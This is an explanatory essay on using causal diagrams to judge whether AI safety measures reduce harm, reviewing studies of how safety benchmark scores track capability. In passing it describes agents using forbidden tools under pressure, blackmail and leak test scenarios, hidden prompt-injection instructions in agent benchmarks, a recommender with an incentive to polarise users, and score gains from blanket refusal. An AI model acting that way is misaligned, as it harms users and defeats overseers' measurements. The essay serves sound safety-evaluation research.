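# Causal diagrams for judging whether AI safety measures reduce harm

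## What a causal diagram is and how to read one

A causal diagram is a drawing in which arrows run from causes to their effects. Each arrow connects two variables, which are things that can differ from case to case, such as a patient's age, the size of a crop, or the number of people who use an AI model. No path along the arrows leads back to its own start. Mathematicians call such a drawing a directed acyclic graph, or DAG. Researchers in epidemiology and the social sciences use these diagrams when they cannot run an experiment and need to decide whether existing records can show that one thing causes another.

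Suppose somebody lists the AI models on the market, counts the safety measures on each and the incidents each has had, and finds that the models with more safety measures have had more incidents. (A safety measure here is anything a developer or regulator does to reduce harm from an AI system, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests, filtering its output, or restricting who gets access.) The measures may be failing, or developers may be putting the most measures on the models that worry them most. In the second case, the list could look the same even if every measure worked, because those models would have had still more incidents without them. Somebody with only this list could not tell which explanation is right, and a longer list would not help.

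An analyst has to define the causal question and the target population before drawing a diagram, which is the order given in *Methods in causal inference. Part 1* (Bulbulia, 2024). For an output filter, that means deciding which models the answer applies to, what counts as harm, and whether to compare the filter with no filter or with the weaker one the developer already had.

### Variables, arrows and paths

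The puzzle about the list needs three variables to begin with, which are capability, the safety measure, and harm. Capability is what a system is able to do, whether or not it ever does it. Harm is damage that occurs in the world, which is not quite the same as an incident that somebody records. An arrow runs from capability to the safety measure because developers look at what a model can do before they decide how much protection it needs. Another runs from capability to harm because a model that can write working malware gives its users more to do damage with than a model that cannot. The third arrow, from the safety measure to harm, is the one in question.

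An arrow stands for a direct effect, but Greenland and Pearl (2017), in *Causal Diagrams*, point out that an effect is direct only relative to a level of detail. The arrow from the filter to harm leaves out intermediate steps such as withheld answers and frustrated users. An arrow also doesn't show the size or sign of an effect. It is drawn the same way whether the measure lowers harm, raises it, or lowers it for some users and raises it for others. A missing arrow is a stronger claim than a drawn one because it rules out a direct effect.

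Developers add safety measures after an incident. Drawing this as an arrow from harm back to the safety measure would create a loop. Analysts avoid the loop by giving each variable a date, so that harm in March affects safety measures in April, which affect harm in May.

A path is any route from one variable to another along the arrows, followed in either direction. In the three-variable diagram, two paths connect the safety measure with harm. One is the arrow from the measure to harm, and the other runs through capability: safety measure ← capability → harm. Only the first path carries an effect of the measure, but both produce an association in the data, so the association in the list of models combines the two.

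### Chain, fork and collider

Longer paths consist of three-variable pieces, which come in only three shapes. The shapes differ in how the two outer variables are related when an analyst conditions on the middle one, which means comparing only cases where it has the same value.

In a chain, the middle variable, called a mediator, passes an effect along, as in output filter → dangerous instructions that reach users → harm. Because the filter affects harm, the two are associated in the data. If the filter works in no other way, the association vanishes when the analyst compares only models that delivered the same number of dangerous instructions, and an effective filter seems to do nothing. UC Davis' *Graphical Representation of Causal Effects*, a teaching chapter, classifies this mistake as over-adjustment. An analyst who wants the whole effect of the filter should not adjust for the mediator.

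In a fork, the middle variable is a common cause of the outer two, as in safety measure ← capability → harm. The outer variables are associated even if neither affects the other. The middle variable should be held fixed, because among models of equal capability this path no longer contributes to the association between the measure and harm. Such a common cause is called a confounder, and it can hide a real effect or create the appearance of one. Greenland and Pearl note that associations along different open paths may cancel. If a filter prevents some harm but is used on models whose extra capability adds the same amount, it would show no association with harm.

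People often misread colliders, in which two arrows meet at a middle variable that is a common effect of the outer two. Say a monitoring system flags a conversation for human review if the user has bad intentions or if the model malfunctions (bad intentions → flag ← malfunction). The two causes may be unrelated across all conversations, but they are correlated among the flagged ones, because a flagged conversation with a harmless user must have involved a malfunction. An analyst who reads only flagged conversations will find that the model malfunctions less often with malicious users, and might mistake this result of the filtering for a real effect of user intent.

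The association does not depend on such a strict rule. *Causal Diagrams for Epidemiologic Research* (Greenland, Pearl and Robins, 1999) gives an example with made-up numbers. Two unrelated causes are each present in half of a population of 4,000. The first always adds 40 percentage points to the risk of some effect and the second always adds 20, on top of a base risk of 20%. The effect then occurs in 2,000 people. Of these, 1,400 have the first cause, and 800 of the 1,400 (57%) also have the second. Of the 600 without the first cause, 400 (67%) have the second. The two causes are therefore negatively associated among people with the effect, with an odds ratio of 2/3. The odds ratio is also 2/3 among the 2,000 people without the effect.

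A path of any length is open, meaning it can carry association, unless a variable on it closes it. The middle variable of a chain or fork closes the path if the analyst holds that variable fixed. A collider closes the path unless the analyst holds fixed the collider or anything it affects, because even a later effect of the collider carries some information about the collider's causes. Two variables with no open path between them are "d-separated", and they will show no association if the diagram is right.

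### Seeing and setting

P(harm | safety measure) is the probability of harm among the models that happen to have the safety measure. The bar means "given that we see". An insurer pricing a policy for a model, and knowing only that it has the measure, needs this probability. A regulator deciding whether to require the measure needs P(harm | do(safety measure)), the probability of harm if somebody put the measure on every model, whether or not the model is worrying. Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, defines the do-expression as the frequency of an outcome when someone enforces a condition uniformly over the population.

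Observational data alone cannot show what would happen if we set a variable ourselves. As Pearl observes, we can't tell from the joint distribution of symptoms and diseases whether curing the symptoms would cure the disease. Someone has to supply the causal direction from outside the data and record it in the diagram's arrows.

*Causal diagrams for empirical research* (Pearl, 1995) describes each variable as a function of its direct causes and a random disturbance. In the AI example, capability depends only on chance (or on things outside the diagram), the safety measure depends on capability and chance, and harm depends on capability, the safety measure and chance. Setting the safety measure to a value s means replacing the safety measure's equation with "safety measure = s" and leaving the other two unchanged. In the diagram, this removes the arrow from capability to the safety measure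 and keeps every other arrow. The measure and harm are then no longer connected by the path that ran through capability, so any association that remains between them is the measure's effect on harm.

A randomised experiment removes the arrow from capability to the filter. If a developer tosses a coin to decide which deployments get the filter, the coin is the only cause of the filter, so capability has no arrow into it. Without randomisation, the arrow remains and the analyst has to account for it.

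### The back-door criterion and the adjustment formula

Pearl's 1995 paper opens with an example from the statistician William Cochran that resembles the AI puzzle. Farmers fumigate soil to kill eelworms and so raise the yield of oats. They insist on choosing which plots to fumigate, and their choice depends on how bad the eelworms were last year. The fumigated plots are therefore worse to begin with, so comparing them with the other plots is misleading, however many plots there are. Nobody measured last year's eelworms or the birds that eat them. Pearl shows that, if his diagram is correct, eelworm counts from before the treatment, after it and at the end of the season would still be enough to compute the total effect of fumigation on yield.

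The test he uses for the simpler cases is the back-door criterion. A back-door path is a path between the safety measure and harm that starts with an arrow pointing into the safety measure. A set of variables is enough to adjust for if it meets two conditions:

- it contains nothing that the safety measure affects;
- holding the set fixed closes every back-door path.

In the three-arrow diagram the only back-door path runs through capability, the safety measure does not affect capability, and so capability alone will do. The effect is then

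P(h | do(s)) = Σc P(h | s, c) P(c)

Here h stands for harm, s for a particular setting of the safety measure (say, "filter on"), and c for a level of capability. P(h | s, c) is the share of cases with harm among models at capability level c with setting s, which one can count. P(c) is the share of all models at level c. Σc means adding up the results for every level of capability.

The formula follows from striking out the equation. Before any intervention, the probability of a given combination of capability, measure and harm is P(c) × P(s | c) × P(h | s, c). Setting the measure removes the middle factor, because capability no longer affects whether the measure is used, and summing over c gives the formula. The ordinary association, P(h | s) = Σc P(h | s, c) P(c | s), differs only in having P(c | s) where the formula has P(c). It therefore weights each level of capability by how common that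 level is among models with the measure. If developers reserve the measure for their most capable models, nearly all the weight goes to the levels where harm is most likely anyway. The adjusted figure uses the same weights for "filter on" and "filter off", so a difference between the two cannot come from capability.

Adjusting for a confounder can open a new path between treatment and outcome if the confounder is also a collider. Greenland and colleagues described an example, a study of antihistamines and asthma in first-graders. Air pollution affects bronchial reactivity and antihistamine use, sex affects bronchial reactivity and asthma, and reactivity affects both antihistamine use and asthma. When they asked people they knew for the smallest set of variables to adjust for, by far the most common answer was reactivity alone. That answer is wrong because reactivity is also a collider between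 pollution and sex, so holding it fixed opens the path antihistamines ← pollution → reactivity ← sex → asthma. The analyst needs to adjust for reactivity and either pollution or sex.

The same shape could easily occur with AI. A developer's budget may raise capability and also pay for safety measures, while technical material in the training data raises capability and, by a separate route, harm. Adjusting for capability alone would open a path from the measure through budget and training data to harm, so one would also have to measure and adjust for either the budget or the data. Greenland and colleagues trace the faulty intuition to laboratory work, where controlling a variable means physically holding it constant. If a doctor holds a patient's cholesterol constant, body weight and genes can no longer act through it. A statistician who compares patients with equal cholesterol doesn't block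 those effects, and the comparison makes weight and genes associated with each other.

Pearl calls an effect identifiable when it can be worked out from the diagram plus unlimited data on the measured variables. An unmeasured confounder often makes an effect unidentifiable, but not always. Pearl's "front-door" criterion covers the case where a measured mediator carries the whole effect, nothing confounds the cause with the mediator, and the cause itself blocks every back-door path from the mediator to the outcome. In his example, smoking is the cause, tar in the lungs is the mediator, and cancer is the outcome, with an unobserved gene that might influence both smoking and cancer. For an output filter, the mediator would be the dangerous instructions that reach users. Capability presumably affects how many of those a model produces, which breaks the second condition, so the criterion seems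 not to apply when capability is unmeasured.

### Origins

The geneticist Sewall Wright drew the first causal diagrams and, in *The Method of Path Coefficients* (1934), dated the method to his papers of 1918, 1920 and 1921. *Wright's path analysis* (Dong, 2024) describes the 1920 study, in which Wright wanted to find out how far heredity determines the coat patterns of guinea pigs. He drew arrows based on what he knew about inheritance and turned them into equations that he could solve with measured correlations. In a randomly mating group, he attributed 42.2% of the variation to heredity, 57.5% to irregularities in development and almost none to the environment. Hardly any statisticians took notice. Dong attributes this partly to the hostility of Karl Pearson, who thought causation unscientific, and partly to the strange notation and the fact that statisticians did not yet think in terms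 of models. Social scientists rediscovered the method decades later. By the 1980s researchers had begun to read the diagrams as probability models, and in the 1990s Pearl and others made them into a tool for predicting the effects of interventions, without Wright's assumption that effects are linear and add up. Greenland, Pearl and Robins introduced the tool to epidemiologists in 1999.

### Causal influence diagrams

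AI safety researchers also use causal influence diagrams, which differ from causal diagrams despite the similar name. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines a causal influence diagram as a DAG with special nodes for an agent's decision and for its utility, the quantity it tries to maximise. The remaining nodes are ordinary variables, and arrows into the decision show what the agent can observe when it chooses. In one of the paper's examples, a recommender system decides which posts to show and gets its utility from clicks. The posts affect clicks directly and also through the user's opinions. The system may therefore have an incentive to shift those opinions, for instance with polarising content that makes the user's clicks easier to predict.

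*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) proves that, in a diagram with a single decision, an incentive to control a variable is possible if and only if a path along the arrows leads from the decision through that variable to the utility. For example, a lecturer who cares about test results and is deciding whether to put a lecture online can have an incentive to control attendance, because the decision affects attendance and attendance affects test results. The lecturer has no incentive to control student illness, which affects attendance but is not affected by the decision.

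If we assume that an agent is good at pursuing its objective, we can use an influence diagram to predict what it would want to influence, without any incident data. A causal diagram for judging safety measures has no utility node, and we use it to work out how much harm would change if somebody imposed a measure. For the recommender, the influence diagram helps us judge whether the system has a reason to polarise its users, while the causal diagram helps us judge whether a limit on polarising posts left them better off. Older papers use the names interchangeably. Greenland and colleagues, for example, list "influence diagrams" as another term for causal diagrams.

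## Capability, safety measures and harm as variables that can be measured

Each variable in a diagram needs a definition precise enough that two people looking at the same model would write down the same value. Otherwise, two analysts can agree on every arrow and still get different answers from the same records, for instance because one counts harm per conversation and the other per year.

### The unit

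The unit is whatever each row of the data describes, such as a conversation, a deployed model, a developer, or the whole world in a given year. The choice of unit can reverse the conclusion about whether a safety measure reduced harm. Suppose a filter blocks a request for malware, and the user gets the malware from a competitor's model instead. The filter prevented harm if the unit is the conversation or the model, but not if it is the world. A regulator presumably cares most about the world, but there is only one world to observe.

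The unit also affects what can confound a comparison. Capability hardly varies across a single model's conversations, so it can't explain why filtered conversations turn out better or worse than unfiltered ones, although the danger of the requests might. Capability varies a great deal across models, so it could confound a comparison between them.

### General and dangerous capability

General capability is skill across many ordinary tasks, such as maths, reading and coding. Dangerous capability is the ability to do a specific harmful task, such as breaking into a computer network. The arrow from capability to harm mostly represents the effect of dangerous capability, but researchers often measure general capability instead because it is easier.

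General capability can be a good stand-in for dangerous knowledge. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) compared models' general capability with their scores on WMDP, a test of knowledge that would help somebody build biological or chemical weapons or carry out cyberattacks. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two measures put the models in the same order and −1 if the orders are opposite. The correlation was between −0.81 and −0.88 for the three subjects. It is negative because they scored the test in reverse, counting less knowledge as safer, so the models that were better at ordinary tasks usually also had more dangerous knowledge.

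General capability fails as a stand-in for dangerous capability when a developer deliberately removes dangerous knowledge from a model and leaves its other abilities alone. Dangerous capability is then a mediator as well as a reason for having the safety measure, because the measure changes it. Treating capability before and after the measure as separate variables solves this, with the earlier one as a possible confounder and the later one as a possible mediator.

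### Harm per use and harm in total

Total harm is the amount of use multiplied by the harm per use. In an invented example, a model without a filter has 10 million conversations a month, and 4 in every million lead to harm, or 40 cases. The developer adds a filter that cuts the rate to 2 per million. Schools and hospitals now feel able to buy the model, so use rises to 30 million conversations a month, and there are 60 cases. The filter raised total harm by half, even though it halved the harm per use. Anyone who reports only one of these figures should say which it is.

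Damage in the world also differs from damage that the safety measure itself causes. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) illustrates this with two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. The first cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% survive. The second cures 80% and kills 20%. Survival is the same, but under the second treatment 10% of patients die who would have survived without treatment.

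Richens and colleagues capture the difference by comparing each person's outcome with what would have happened under a stated default action. They add up the losses as harm and the gains as benefit, and prove that the effect on the average outcome is benefit minus harm. In the example, this is 30 − 0 percentage points for the gentler treatment and 40 − 10 for the deadlier one.

The same thing could happen with filters. A filter might block instructions for a poison and also block a nurse who needs to know a drug's lethal dose. Two filters could lower total damage equally, and so have the same P(harm | do(filter)), while only one injures people who would otherwise have been fine. Collecting more outcome data would not show which one, because nobody can observe the same conversation both with and without the filter. Richens and colleagues need the equations behind the diagram as well as its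 arrows to calculate the harm. The arrow from the safety measure to harm therefore represents a net effect relative to the analyst's chosen default.

### Why "safety measure" has no single effect

The expression do(safety measure) only makes sense if "safety measure" names something that somebody could do. Statisticians call the relevant condition consistency, which means that if a model has setting s, the harm we observe is the harm we would have observed if somebody had set it to s. Consistency fails when s covers several things with different effects.

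Refusal training, output filters and access limits act at different points. Refusal training changes what the model tends to answer. An output filter blocks some answers before they reach the user, without changing the model. An access limit changes who can use the model, but not the model or its answers.

In another invented example, a model with no safety measure causes 10 cases of damage per million conversations. Refusal training alone would bring this down to 8, a filter alone to 5, and an access limit alone to 2. In one year, 80% of the protected models have refusal training, 10% have a filter and 10% have an access limit. Their average is 7.1 cases, so "a safety measure" seems to prevent 2.9. A few years later the shares are 20%, 20% and 60%. The average is now 3.8 and the apparent effect has more than doubled to 6.2, although none of the three measures works better than before.

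Adjusting for capability doesn't solve this problem, because models of equal capability still have different safety measures, and the estimate still averages over whatever mix they have. Counting the measures on each model is no better, because a count gives a filter the same weight as a line in the terms of service. If a regulator used the estimate to justify a rule requiring every model to have a safety measure, the rule would have the effect of whichever measure developers chose in response, which might well be the cheapest.

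Even "output filter" is not fully specific, since filters differ in what they look for and how easily they trigger. No definition can list every detail, but this one is good enough if the remaining differences between filters have little effect on harm, or if the mix of filters in the data is close to the mix a policy would produce.

### The diagram with six variables

Use, recorded incidents and test scores now join capability, the safety measure and harm. With one deployed model in one month as the unit, the definitions could be:

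| Variable | What the analyst writes down |
|---|---|
| Capability | What the model could do before the safety measure was in place, general or dangerous (state which) |
| Safety measure | One named measure, on or off |
| Use | Number of conversations, and who has them |
| Harm | Damage in the world that results from the model's use |
| Recorded incident | Harm that somebody noticed and entered in a record |
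| Test score | The model's result on a named safety benchmark, which is a fixed set of test questions or tasks with a scoring rule |

The arrows are:

- from capability to the safety measure, use, harm and the test score;
- from the safety measure to use, harm and the test score;
- from use to harm;
- from harm to the recorded incident.

Recorded incidents measure harm only roughly, because reporting depends on more than the harm itself. The diagram has no arrow from the test score to harm. A developer who raised the score by training the model on the test questions would not make anyone safer. The score and harm are associated because capability and the safety measure affect both. Developers respond to bad scores, but the arrow for that response runs from the score to the next month's safety measure.

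Whether the diagram needs an arrow from the safety measure to the test score depends on the measure. Refusal training changes the model itself, so it is present in any test. A filter affects the score only if the testers leave it on. An access limit doesn't affect the score, because the testers have access. A benchmark score could therefore stay the same after a developer adopts its most effective safety measure.

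### A safety score has two causes

A safety benchmark is meant to measure how safe a model is, but capability and safety measures both have arrows leading to the score in the diagram above. The score is therefore a collider. If both causes raise it, then among models with the same score, the more capable ones will tend to have weaker safety measures.

Ren and colleagues were the first to measure how strongly capability might influence scores across many safety benchmarks. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks and rescaled each benchmark to have mean 0 and variance 1. Then they computed the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of benchmark scores that varies most across the models. Each model's value on that sum is its capability score, which accounted for 70.8% of the variance in the capability benchmarks. Finally, they calculated the rank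 correlation between the capability score and each safety benchmark, with every safety benchmark oriented so that higher meant safer.

MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions that developers use to show that a model is "aligned" with human preferences, had a correlation of 78.7%, or 0.787. The capability benchmarks had a mean correlation of only 0.675 with one another. (That comparison is slightly unfair, because a combination of 12 benchmarks is less noisy than any one of them and so is easier to correlate with.) About half of the safety benchmarks tracked capability closely. Others tracked it weakly or in the opposite direction:

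| Benchmark | What earns a higher score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.822 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.812 |
| MT-Bench | Answers that a grader likes | 0.787 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions | 0.332 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Not favouring stereotypes | 0.285 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts meant to defeat refusals | −0.314 |
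| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Not guessing from stereotypes | −0.373 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Less harmful conduct in text adventure games | −0.499 |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's preferred answer | −0.668 |

A benchmark's label was a poor guide to how closely its scores tracked general capability. BBQ tests for social bias, but on the questions where the text gives the answer, its scores had a correlation of 0.768 with capability. Ren and colleagues criticize developers, including Google DeepMind, for reporting results on these questions as evidence of safety.

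In one case the two causes can be separated with algebra. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it claims to be 70% confident. Researchers often measure this with the Brier score, where lower is better. Let c be the stated confidence and p the share of answers that are correct at that confidence. Then, in the form Ren and colleagues use,

Brier score = E[(p − c)²] + E[p(1 − p)]

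where E means the average over answers. The first term is calibration error. The second is small whenever the model is nearly always right, however badly it judges its own confidence. Across language models, performance on the Brier score had a correlation of 0.955 with accuracy. When Ren and colleagues used only the square root of the first term, the correlation was 0.201. The models and their answers were the same, and only the formula had changed.

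Most benchmarks can't be separated so clearly into tests of safety and tests of capability, and for these a high correlation with capability is ambiguous. The benchmark may be an ability test that has been labelled a safety test. Ability may also make models safer, as when a model that knows more medicine gives less dangerous advice. Or developers may do more safety training on their strongest models, in which case capability affects the score through the safety measure. Ren and colleagues favour the view that such a benchmark is probably measuring capability, but a correlation across 26 models can't rule out the alternatives. Adam Khoja, a co-author, conceded in a discussion of the paper that the correlations don't establish an intrinsic or causal connection. He noted that they depend on the choice of capability benchmarks and models, and might not hold for more capable models or new safety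 techniques. He defended them as a practical first step towards finding out which safety problems will persist as models grow.

### Scores for agents

In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) examined four safety benchmarks for agents by running them on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. Agents are AI systems that act through tools such as email or a web browser. In R-Judge, a model reads the log of an agent's actions and decides whether they were unsafe. InjecAgent and AgentDojo hide malicious instructions in material that the agent reads while working. AgentHarm gives the agent harmful tasks that take several steps.

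A model can score 0.690 on R-Judge's main metric, F1, without any judgment, by answering "unsafe" for every log. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are correct) and recall (the share of unsafe logs that the model labels unsafe). Such a model has a recall of 1, and its precision is the share of logs that are unsafe, 0.527, so F1 = 2 × 0.527 / (1 + 0.527) = 0.690. Five of the 21 models with usable answers scored lower, even though all five could tell safe logs from unsafe ones to some extent.

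The influence of capability also depended on the scoring rule. F1 had a correlation of 0.76 with MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Specificity, the share of harmless logs that a model labels as harmless, had a correlation of only 0.16 with MMLU, even though both scores came from the same answers.

AgentHarm has a different problem. It counts an agent as safe when the agent attempts a harmful task and fails. This is reasonable in one sense, since a failed attempt does no damage, but that safety disappears once the agent improves, whereas an agent that refuses may keep refusing. A more capable agent can therefore get a lower safety score even if its willingness to do harm hasn't changed.

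Across 18 models, Wang and colleagues found almost no correlation (+0.02) between safety on AgentHarm and the ability to recognise harmless logs in R-Judge. They had earlier thought there was a trade-off, because the correlation among seven models was −0.64. When they repeatedly drew seven of the 18 models at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. The 18-model correlation was also unstable, ranging from −0.22 to +0.39 depending on which developer's models they left out.

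They then asked whether the safety scores were related to other behaviour once capability was out of the way. They ranked the models on a safety score, on the other behaviour, and on capability (the average of standardised scores on MMLU and GPQA, a hard science exam). They used the capability ranks to predict the other two sets of ranks and correlated what was left over. The behaviours were success at customer-service tasks, avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, and resisting jailbreaks:

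| | Task success | Avoiding blackmail and leaks | Resisting jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, unadjusted | +0.60 | −0.44 | +0.08 |
| R-Judge specificity, adjusted | −0.09 | +0.37 | −0.11 |
| R-Judge balanced accuracy, adjusted | +0.19 | +0.04 | −0.20 |
| InjecAgent, adjusted | +0.16 | +0.28 | +0.21 |
| AgentHarm, adjusted | −0.23 | +0.13 | +0.72 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of a model's accuracy on safe and unsafe logs. Only the 0.72 correlation between AgentHarm and the jailbreak test stands out. Its 95% interval is wide, from 0.17 to 0.97, when Wang and colleagues resample developers. Both tests measure compliance with harmful requests, so the correlation is mostly agreement between two tests of the same thing. The study could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.62 or more, so the small figures in the task-success column don't rule out a relationship. The correlation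 between capability and avoiding blackmail shrank from −0.44 to −0.16 when the researchers extended the blackmail test to 40 models.

All three behaviours are test results, and Wang and colleagues say plainly that none of them estimates harm in deployment. In terms of the diagram, they related some test scores to other test scores. This is a sensible way to check what the scores measure, but the data include no measure of harm.

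### Taking capability out by design

Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025) designed *PropensityBench* to measure a model's propensity, meaning what it *would* do with a dangerous capability rather than what it *can* do. They tried to build the test so that capability would make no difference. Each scenario gives an agent a task and two tools. The agent is told that either tool will do the job, but that one is forbidden because of the damage it would cause. The permitted tool then returns an error every time, while messages about deadlines, budgets and so on put the agent under growing pressure. The score is the percentage of scenarios in which the agent ever uses the forbidden tool.

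With pressure messages, the average score across 12 models was 46.9%, compared with 18.6% without them. OpenAI's o3 had the lowest score at 10.5% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest at 79.0%. The correlation with general capability, as measured by users' votes on the LMArena leaderboard, was about 0.10. Its direction is unclear, because the paper's text describes a correlation with safety and the figure caption describes one with propensity, which is the opposite. Sehwag and colleagues conclude that capability is largely decoupled from propensity. That seems too strong to me for 12 models, since a rough 95% interval around 0.10 runs from about −0.5 to +0.6.

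Giving the agent two equivalent tools removes a capable model's most obvious advantage, but others may remain, such as being better at noticing that the scenario is artificial. The wording also affects the results. When Sehwag and colleagues gave the forbidden tool an innocent name and kept the warnings about it, OpenAI's o4-mini used it in 59.3% of scenarios, up from 15.8%.

### There may be several kinds of safety

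It is convenient to speak of safety and capability as the two causes of a score, but safety may not be one thing. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, looked into this with a method from educational testing. For each benchmark they assumed that the probability of model m giving the response that earns credit on question j is

P = σ(aⱼ(θₘ − bⱼ))

where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The model's standing on the trait is θₘ, the question's difficulty is bⱼ, and aⱼ says how sharply the question separates models just above that difficulty from models just below it. They fitted this to eight benchmarks and 192 models. For the 134 models with complete data, they then looked for a small number of underlying factors that could reproduce the correlations between the eight traits.

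One factor explained only 47% of the variance, while three factors, labelled refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77%. Models that were better at refusing harmful requests tended to do worse on OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless requests that look harmful, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77. Truthfulness was almost unrelated to refusal strictness. If most of the benchmarks in an average safety score measure refusal, a developer could therefore raise a model's score just by making it refuse more of everything.

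Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say they can't cleanly decide between two factors and three. They also didn't adjust for capability in their main analysis, so the truthfulness factor may partly measure capability. TruthfulQA is one of the two benchmarks that define this factor, and Ren and colleagues found that TruthfulQA scores correlate closely with capability.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, took a wider sample of 56 benchmarks and 53 models. They grouped the benchmarks by what their creators said they measured and checked whether benchmarks in the same group ranked the models alike. Capability benchmarks generally did, but safety benchmarks often didn't, and the correlations among benchmarks for refusal, bias or the detection of unsafe content were frequently near zero or negative. Desai and colleagues say this needn't mean the benchmarks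 are bad, because a concept like bias may have many unrelated parts.

They also confirmed that BBQ's accuracy score is closer to reasoning benchmarks than to other bias benchmarks. In one BBQ question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to answer who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model may answer "John", but so may a model that is bad at reading comprehension.

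A benchmark's format also affects its scores. Whether two benchmarks used the same format (multiple choice, free text with an exact match, or free text with a language model as judge) predicted their correlation better than whether they were meant to measure the same concept, with regression coefficients of 0.275 for format and 0.138 for concept. If a developer's safety score goes up, the model may have become safer, more capable, or just better at writing answers that a judge model rates highly.

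### What removing capability does, and when it removes too much

Suppose, with invented numbers, that capability C has a variance of 1 and that a model's safety score is

T = 0.6C + U

where U is unrelated to capability and has a variance of 0.64. The correlation between T and C is 0.6. Removing capability statistically means predicting T from C and keeping the remainder, which is U.

Removing capability from the score is exactly right if U is the model's safety and the 0.6C is there only because capable models understand the test questions better. But the benchmark might be perfect, so that T *is* the model's safety, and capable models might be safer because they see through disguised requests. Then removing capability throws away 36% of the real variation in safety, and two models with the same remainder could differ a lot in how safely they behave. The scores would be identical in both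 cases, so we can't tell which case we are in by analyzing them. We need to know whether capability affects the score directly or by making the model safer.

Whether the loss matters depends on the question. Ren and colleagues want to find research that makes models safer than they would have become anyway as developers scale them up, so they are right to remove everything that comes with capability, including real safety. A hospital choosing between two models has no reason to care whether the safer one is safer because it is more capable, so it should use the unadjusted score, provided it reflects safety at all.

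Ren and colleagues would reply that safety gained through capability is not a net gain, because the same increase in capability makes a model more useful to criminals. I think this is right about total harm. In the diagram, capability affects harm by several paths, so a model can become more truthful and more dangerous at the same time. A safety score therefore shouldn't be treated as a measure of total harm, but the gain in truthfulness is still real.

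To estimate the effect of a safety measure on harm, an analyst should adjust only for capability before the safety measure was applied, since later capability may be a mediator. The accuracy of this adjustment depends on how well capability is measured. Wang and colleagues point out that MMLU and GPQA test knowledge but not skills such as planning and using tools, so their adjusted figures probably still reflect some differences in capability.

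Measuring capability too broadly can also remove too much from the scores. Desai and colleagues didn't remove general ability from their comparisons, but suggest that future work could do so by taking out the first principal component of all the benchmarks. Ren and colleagues computed their first component from capability benchmarks alone. Of the 56 benchmarks in Desai and colleagues' study, 39 are safety benchmarks, so the first component could easily partly measure safety, and taking it out would remove that part of safety from every score.

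## What the arrows and the missing arrows assume

An analyst who computes the effect of a safety measure from a causal diagram assumes that no arrow is missing, that no common cause is missing, that nothing in the diagram causes itself, and that somebody can change one variable from outside without disturbing how the others work. Each of these assumptions can be false, often without leaving a trace in the data.

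### Missing arrows

Leaving an arrow out of a causal diagram is a stronger assumption than drawing one, because it sets the size of the effect to exactly zero. As Ellison and Rhoma (2025) point out in *Directed acyclic graphs as conceptual and analytical tools*, there is no other way to fix the size of an effect in a causal diagram.

The six-variable diagram in the previous section has 9 of the 15 arrows it could have, so it contains six such zeros. One of them is between the test score and use. This zero is wrong if hospitals buy whichever model has the best safety score, because a better score then brings more users and so more harm, a path that isn't in the diagram. Another zero, between the safety measure and recorded incidents, is wrong for any measure that includes monitoring, because monitoring picks up incidents that nobody would otherwise have noticed.

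Any earlier variable might affect any later one, so the cautious policy is to draw every arrow that the order of events allows. But a diagram with every possible arrow has no implications that data could contradict. For example, the three-arrow diagram of capability, safety measure and harm fits any data on those three variables.

### Missing common causes

A causal diagram should also include every common cause of any two of its variables, even if nobody has measured it. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) call this condition causal sufficiency in *Causal Inference*, which compares three approaches to the subject.

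Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of developers are careful and half are careless. Careful developers vet their customers, so their models cause 2 cases of harm per million conversations, compared with 6 for the careless developers' models. An output filter that has no effect is installed on 90% of the careful developers' models and 10% of the careless ones'. Models with the filter then average 2.4 cases and models without it average 5.6, so the useless filter seems to prevent more than half of the harm. An analyst who has no record of which developers vet their customers cannot detect this mistake from the data.

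An analyst who suspects a common cause but can't measure it should still draw it, usually as a double-headed arrow between the two variables it affects. Some unmeasured common causes don't bias the result, such as a common cause of use and test scores when the analyst only wants the effect of the filter on harm and doesn't adjust for test scores.

### Changing one mechanism and leaving the rest alone

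Replacing a safety measure's equation to set its value is legitimate only if the other equations would stay the same, an assumption Wang and colleagues call autonomy or modularity. For a filter, this means that the risk of harm at a given level of capability must be the same whether the developer chose the filter or a regulator imposed it.

That assumption could easily be false. A developer who wants a filter will tune it, read its logs and fix the gaps. A developer who installs one to comply with a law may leave it on the weakest setting the law permits. An estimate of the law's effect based on the willing developers' records would then be too high. (One could also describe these as two different measures.) Wang and colleagues mention that modularity can also fail when a treatment changes how people report the outcome. A law that requires filters might also require developers to report incidents,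 and recorded incidents could go up while harm went down.

Wang and colleagues cite the philosopher Nancy Cartwright, who argues that many real systems don't consist of parts that we can change separately. Language models are a good example, because refusals and useful answers come from the same network weights. A developer who retrains a model to refuse more can't be sure that its other abilities are unchanged.

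*The formal approach to quantitative causal inference in epidemiology* (Daniel, De Stavola and Vansteelandt, 2017) partly answers this objection. The full system of structural equations requires every variable in the diagram to be separately changeable, but estimating the effect of one exposure requires this only of that exposure. So a regulator who plans to impose a filter doesn't need to know whether anyone could change capability by itself.

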